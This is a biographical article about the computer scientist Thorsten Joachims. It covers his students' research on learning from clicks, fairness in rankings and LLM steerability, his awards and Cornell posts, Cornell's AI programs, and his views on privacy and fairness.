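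Other rules did worse or only seemed to do better. Preferring later clicks to earlier ones gave 67.2% in the first phase and 28.6% with reversed lists. Preferring a clicked result to an unclicked one just below it gave 84.1% in the first phase, but a user who blindly clicked the first result every time would have scored 62.4% by this rule.

The study was small, especially its second phase, and all the participants were students. The 2002 rule always favors a lower result over a higher one, so a program that learned from nothing else could satisfy every preference by reversing the old ranking. In Striver, Joachims had countered this problem by adding, for each clicked page, 50 preferences for that page over randomly chosen candidates.

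### Students and co-authors

Filip Radlinski, who completed his doctorate at Cornell in 2008, worked with Joachims on query chains, in which a user rewords a search until it succeeds. A click on a result from a later query can then count as a preference for that result over ones the user passed over earlier. Joachims, Radlinski and colleagues (2007) reported in *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations* that such preferences were also reasonably accurate. Radlinski and Joachims also developed Striver's merged lists into interleaving. In one version, two rankings take turns adding results to a merged list, and each click counts for the ranking that added the result. Radlinski has been a research scientist at Google in London since 2016, according to his *Brief CV*.

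Yisong Yue was Joachims's doctoral student, and Yue's CV lists Robert Kleinberg as a second research supervisor. Together they formulated the dueling bandits problem, in which a program must find the best of many options, such as ranking methods, when each trial reveals only which of two options won. Because users have to put up with poor options during the search, the aim is to drop them quickly. Yue is now a professor at the California Institute of Technology, according to Caltech Library's *Yue, Yisong*.

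Adith Swaminathan's CV also lists Joachims as his doctoral adviser. Swaminathan's 2017 thesis dealt with logs that record how users reacted to what a system did, but not how they would have reacted to something else. If the old system showed an item in 10% of cases and a new one would show it in 30%, each logged click on that item counts three times in estimating how well the new system would do. These estimates become erratic when the two systems differ greatly, so Swaminathan and Joachims designed their learning method to penalize estimates that vary widely.

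In 2017, they and Tobias Schnabel, a co-author on several papers, used the same kind of weighting to correct position bias. If users look at the fifth result in only one search out of five, a click there counts five times, to make up for the users who would have clicked but never looked. This removes the need to compare clicked and skipped results, but the system must know how often users look at each position. One way to estimate this is to swap results at random and measure how the clicks change. Aman Agarwal, Joachims and others later showed how to estimate it from logs of several different rankings, without deliberately changing the results. This weighting does not by itself correct for the trust that the eye-tracking study found, because trust affects clicks on results users have already seen.

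Ashudeep Singh and Joachims turned to the interests of the people and products being ranked in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018). In their example, three men and three women apply for jobs, and the men's estimated relevance is only 0.03 higher on average. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first. Under a common formula for how attention falls with rank, the men then get an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39. Singh and Joachims's method varies the order between searches, using the most useful mix of rankings that meets a chosen fairness rule, such as exposure in proportion to relevance.

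Academic Tree, a user-edited genealogy of researchers, also lists Thomas Finley, Benyah Shaparenko and Ruben Sipos as graduate students of Joachims. Finley worked on SVMstruct, Shaparenko traced how ideas spread through collections of documents without links or citations, and Sipos worked on automatic summaries.

### The admission essays

In March 2025, Joachims published *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* with Jinsook Lee, A. J. Alvero and René Kizilcec. They asked whose writing the models' text resembles, which they call alignment, and whether a prompt can change that, which they call steerability.

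The human texts were admission essays by 30,000 applicants to a selective university. The researchers had language models write two more sets of essays. The prompts for the first set contained only the question the applicants had answered, while those for the second also described an applicant's demographic background. The researchers compared the words and the variation between sentences in all three sets. If the models were steerable, telling a model that the writer was, for instance, the first in the family to attend college should have made its essay more like those of such applicants.

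Adding the applicant's sex, race, family education or place of residence to the prompt had remarkably little effect, and did not make the essays read like that group's writing. Essays generated with and without these details both differed from the human ones, whichever model and method of analysis the researchers used. The two generated sets were also more like each other than like the human essays, so the demographic details did not restore the variety of human writing.

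In 2024 the four researchers and other colleagues had compared more than 150,000 application essays with over 25,000 written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The generated essays varied less and most closely resembled those of male students from more privileged backgrounds. The 2025 study followed up by testing whether one obvious change to the prompt would help.

However, a demographic label gives a model little information about an applicant. Applicants who use a chatbot can give it their own experiences and drafts and then edit the result, so the study does not show what AI-assisted applications look like. Its human essays came from one selective university, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. A difference in style also does not show that an essay is worse or would hurt an applicant's chances.

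Schnabel, now at Microsoft Research, and Swaminathan, now at Netflix, have studied steerability in a different task, rewriting text. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, they worked with Chang and colleagues to test whether models could rewrite texts toward set goals, such as a certain reading difficulty, and found that the models also changed qualities they should have left alone.

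### Training and prompting language models

Other recent papers apply the group's work on logged feedback to language models. Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, studied systems that write a personalized sentence for each user, such as a film description, and learn from clicks which prompt to give the model. There are so many possible prompts that the log contains little data on any one of them, and the weighting used in Swaminathan's work becomes unreliable. Predicting users' reactions with a separate model avoids this but introduces that model's errors. The researchers instead counted a click on one sentence as evidence about similar sentences, whatever prompt produced them. This worked well on benchmarks they had built themselves. *An Off-Policy Learning Approach for Steering Sentence Generation towards Personalization*, a conference paper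 from the same year, likewise describes a method that learns to choose prompts and leaves the language model unchanged.

Joachims also worked on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers. In *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested several models and datasets and found that a model learned most efficiently from problems it had roughly a 50% chance of solving. If its attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, they earn the same reward, and the model cannot learn which was better.

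One way to find problems of medium difficulty is to have the model attempt many problems and discard those that are too easy or too hard, but this wastes computing time. Gao and colleagues instead trained a second model to predict the chance of success. It identified suitable problems 12.1 times as fast on one set of mathematics problems and 16.9 times as fast on another. In February 2026, *Actor-Curator* described a method that reached higher peak scores than theirs within the first 100 training steps, in tests on two small models of about three billion parameters each.

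## Honors, university offices and the current role

By 2020 Joachims had won nine best paper awards and four test-of-time awards, according to SIGKDD Explorations. Test-of-time awards go to papers that are still influential, usually ten years or more after publication. At least three of his four are for papers from 1999 to 2005 on SVMs and clicks, the work that established his reputation.

### Awards for papers

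In 2009, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) chose Joachims's paper on the transductive SVM as the paper from its 1999 conference with the most significant and lasting impact. The transductive SVM learns from unlabeled documents as well as labeled ones. Joachims received $800 and gave a talk looking back on the work. The runners-up were a paper on reinforcement learning by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell and one by Justin Boyan, who had worked with Joachims on the LASER search engine. Two of the seven committee members had ties to the paper or to Joachims. Léon Bottou had published a faster algorithm for transductive SVMs, and Stefan Wrobel had written a textbook chapter with Joachims and Morik.

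His 2002 paper on learning from clickthrough data won the test-of-time award of KDD, the main conference on data mining. According to a blog post about the paper, it won because it had introduced the problem of ranking documents from clicks and led to much further research, and because many applications used its Ranking SVM algorithm. Textbooks had also taken it up. The idea now seemed so obvious to the blogger that he or she found it hard to believe it was new in 2002. SIGKDD's *KDD Test of Time Award* lists winners starting in 2014, and the paper probably won that year or the next.

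SIGIR's *Test of Time Award Winners* lists Joachims and his four co-authors as the 2016 winners for their 2005 eye-tracking study. SIGIR, the information retrieval group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), reprinted the study in its newsletter, SIGIR Forum, in 2017. The 2020 interview gives only the number of awards, so it is unclear which paper won the fourth.

Two of Joachims's best paper awards came from KDD. *Query Chains*, by Radlinski and Joachims, won the best student paper award in 2005 for its method of learning from a series of reworded searches. In 2006 Joachims won the best paper award for his algorithm that trains linear SVMs in time proportional to the number of documents.

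### Fellowships and career awards

The ACM made Joachims a fellow in 2014, according to the bibliography page *Thorsten Joachims*. His citation, published on CCC Blog, was for "contributions to the theory and practice of machine learning and information retrieval". That year's 47 new fellows included Leslie Lamport, known for his work on distributed computing, and Johannes Gehrke, also of Cornell.

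Joachims is also a fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). ScholarLink dates this fellowship to 2018, but that year is doubtful because ScholarLink also gives it for his ACM fellowship, where it is four years too late.

In August 2020 he received the Innovation Award of SIGKDD, the ACM group that runs the KDD conference. SIGKDD describes it as the highest honor for technical excellence in data mining. The announcement, published in BigDATAwire as *KDD 2020 Honors Career Achievements in Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining* (2020), covered nearly all his work up to then. It cited his research on SVMs, structured output prediction (the kind of problem that SVMstruct solves) and human bias in information retrieval. It singled out his methods for getting reliable preferences from implicit feedback, correcting bias in learning to rank, and producing rankings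 with fairness guarantees. The fairness work was recent; he and Ashudeep Singh had published *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* two years earlier.

Joachims told SIGKDD Explorations that he saw the prize as recognition for building systems. He had first heard of KDD from his Cornell colleague Jon Kleinberg and first attended in 2002, when he presented the clickthrough paper there. He thought SIGKDD brought industry and universities together better than any other research community. He advised people starting out to publish less and spend more time making each paper convincing.

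In 2021, SIGIR named Joachims one of the 20 founding members of its SIGIR Academy. The founders also included Susan Dumais, whose team at Microsoft had tested SVMs on text in 1998, and C. J. van Rijsbergen, a pioneer of information retrieval. Later members need a nomination, two endorsements and a selection committee's approval, but SIGIR picked the founders because they were already ACM fellows or had won its Salton Award for lifetime achievement, so his membership adds little to what his ACM fellowship already showed about his standing.

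### Offices at Cornell and in the profession

Joachims is the Jacob Gould Schurman Professor at Cornell, with appointments in computer science and information science. His teaching includes introductory machine learning and object-oriented programming. His advanced courses have often covered his research topics, such as predicting structured objects, learning from logged data, and bias and fairness in learning systems.

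ScholarLink also lists his administrative posts. He chaired the Department of Information Science and was associate dean for research in Cornell Bowers, the university's college of computing and information science. He became director of the Cornell AI Initiative, part of the university's Radical Collaboration program, which supports work across disciplines.

Michael Kotlikoff, Cornell's provost (its chief academic officer), became acting president in July 2024. That September the university chose Kavita Bala, the dean of Cornell Bowers, as the next provost. The Cornell Review's *Kavita Bala Named Cornell Provost* reported that Joachims would fill in as dean when she took office on January 1, 2025. According to a profile of Bala by Concordia, the college had added many faculty members under her and put up a new 135,000-square-foot building.

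Joachims was interim dean for ten months. Sorin Lerner, who had chaired the computer science department at the University of California San Diego, began a five-year term as dean on November 1, 2025 (Briefly's *Sorin Lerner named new dean of Cornell Bowers*).

Outside Cornell, Joachims has helped run the conferences where he publishes. The dblp bibliography lists him as an editor of the 2015 KDD proceedings and the 2024 proceedings of RecSys, the conference on recommender systems. He and Karthik Raman used the reviewing for KDD 2015 as a case study in how to combine the opinions of many reviewers, and published the result in a volume dedicated to Katharina Morik. From 2018 to 2020, he and Adith Swaminathan helped organize a yearly RecSys workshop on using logged data to evaluate recommendations.

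### Amazon Music

In 2020 Joachims was working part time for Amazon Music as an Amazon Scholar, a position for academics who keep their university posts. He told SIGKDD Explorations that he liked to visit companies and hear about their current problems and the ones they expected in five years, because these gave him research ideas. At Amazon he could see from the inside how people design and build a large recommendation system.

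Joachims had already worked on music recommendation. He published on predicting playlists in 2012 and worked for years with Douglas Turnbull on helping listeners discover local musicians. Their project Localify.org, described in a 2023 paper, recommends local artists and events.

Joachims also published with researchers at Amazon, including Ben London. Their papers from 2021 to 2024 dealt with problems his Cornell group had worked on earlier, such as estimating position bias and using logs to predict how well a new ranking would do.

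### Vice provost for AI strategy

Cornell appointed Joachims vice provost for artificial intelligence strategy in early 2026, probably January. The Cornell Daily Sun reported the appointment. In this role he again worked with Bala, whom he had replaced as dean a year earlier.

Joachims shares responsibility for AI at Cornell with several other people. In April the university advertised for a director for AI literacy, who would create courses, workshops and online material on AI and contribute to university policy on it. Cornell University's *Director for AI Literacy* (2026) places the director under Steven Jackson, the vice provost for academic innovation, who is therefore in charge of this part of AI education. The director works closely with Joachims's office and also works with a university-wide AI Strategy Council.

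Joachims has a more direct responsibility for the Workplace Innovation and Impact Team, a fellows program that Cornell announced in May. James and Rebecca Morgan, longtime donors to the university, gave $1.25 million over three years to fund it. According to a local news report, *Cornell launches AI fellows initiative backed by $1.25 million donor gift*, Bala and Joachims lead the group that oversees the program. Three others run the program: Ayham Boucher, who leads AI strategy in the university's information technology division; Kathryn Burkgren, an associate vice president for organizational development; and Ben Maddox, the chief information officer.

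The program is meant to change how Cornell is administered rather than how it teaches or does research. Cornell plans to recruit six to eight early-career people a year, for assignments of one to three years, to work on ways to use AI in the university's operations. The first year is for planning, recruitment and setting up a "sandbox", a protected environment in which staff and students can try new tools. Boucher expects fellows to learn from their assignments where AI succeeds and fails in their own fields.

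The gift averages about $417,000 a year. Even if all of it went to the six to eight fellows, each would get between $52,000 and $69,000 a year, leaving nothing for software or training. The program will need other funds to grow as planned, and Cornell has set aside part of the second and third years to work out how to sustain it.

A much larger project followed in October, when Cornell announced free AI accounts for its faculty, staff and students. Faculty, staff and doctoral students in Ithaca and at Cornell Tech, the university's New York City campus, are to get access starting in November, according to *Cornell plans free AI accounts and research training in two-year pilot* (2026). Master's students and undergraduates are to follow in early 2027. The accounts cover OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Code, Microsoft's Copilot Chat and, tentatively, Google's Gemini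 Chat. Maddox said having several suppliers lets people choose the tool that fits their work and lets Cornell adapt as the technology changes.

Under Cornell's contracts, the suppliers may not train new models on what users enter. Faculty and staff must complete an orientation, and anyone who wants tools that act on a user's behalf, such as coding agents, also gets a primer on responsible use. A working group of faculty, staff and students will track how much energy the tools consume. Weill Cornell Medicine, the university's medical school, plans its own release of Claude for work that does not involve protected health information.

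Boucher's AI Innovation Hub, not Joachims's office, is coordinating the rollout, the technical support and the training of faculty and staff. The Cornell AI Initiative does, however, sponsor CoPAIR, a related program for researchers, with the office of the vice provost for research. Researchers in CoPAIR form small groups within a discipline or join one at an existing Cornell center. They test tools, compare methods and work out standards for their field, including when not to use AI.

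### Views on AI and policy

At his 2001 job interview at Cornell, Joachims predicted that click data would soon make the public aware of the threat to privacy, and that regulation would follow. In 2020 he joked to SIGKDD Explorations that he got the job even though his prediction was off by a few decades.

In 2006 the internet company AOL released the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of their names, and reporters soon identified one of the users from her queries. The case made many people aware of how much a search log can reveal. The European Union already had general rules on data protection, dating from 1995, but its much stricter General Data Protection Regulation did not apply until 2018.

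In the same interview, Joachims named privacy and fairness, especially around race and gender, among the industry's biggest challenges. He thought it was past time for data scientists to consider how to make their systems fair to everyone involved. He saw this as partly a technical question, about how a system learns, and partly a policy question, about what the system should do. An online shop, for instance, has sellers as well as customers. Most research had focused only on giving customers good results, although the order of those results also affects how much each seller earns.

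He saw promise in using the methods behind search and recommendation for hiring, college admissions, lending and criminal justice, but warned that these areas are less forgiving, since a bad job recommendation can matter much more than a bad film recommendation. He also wondered how anyone would audit such systems effectively. He said existing laws assumed that people were making their own decisions, in everything from driving to education, and that it was very unclear how society would regulate systems that automate those decisions.

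Some lawmakers have since acted on these concerns. In 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats many uses of AI in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement as high-risk.

Joachims has pursued the same questions in his research. His 2023 paper with Joyce Zhou, *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, concerns the difficulty of holding AI systems accountable when a plausible reason can be found for almost any decision. An auditor who reads such explanations one at a time may miss a pattern of discrimination. With René Kizilcec and others, Joachims studied whether a learned model could replace standardized tests in college admissions. In a 2024 paper they argued, in the words of its title, that ending affirmative action harms diversity without improving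 academic merit.

These concerns are all about systems that make or shape decisions about people. When the interviewer asked in 2020 about the field's biggest challenges, Joachims did not mention catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of advanced AI.

As vice provost, he has stressed human judgment, and when Cornell announced the free accounts, he said that preserving it includes deciding when not to use AI. His eye-tracking study found that people trusted the order of Google's results, which is a reason to take this seriously. Free accounts also make it easier to use AI out of habit. Cornell intends to assess how much people use the tools when the pilot ends, but usage figures alone won't measure how well people decided when not to use them.
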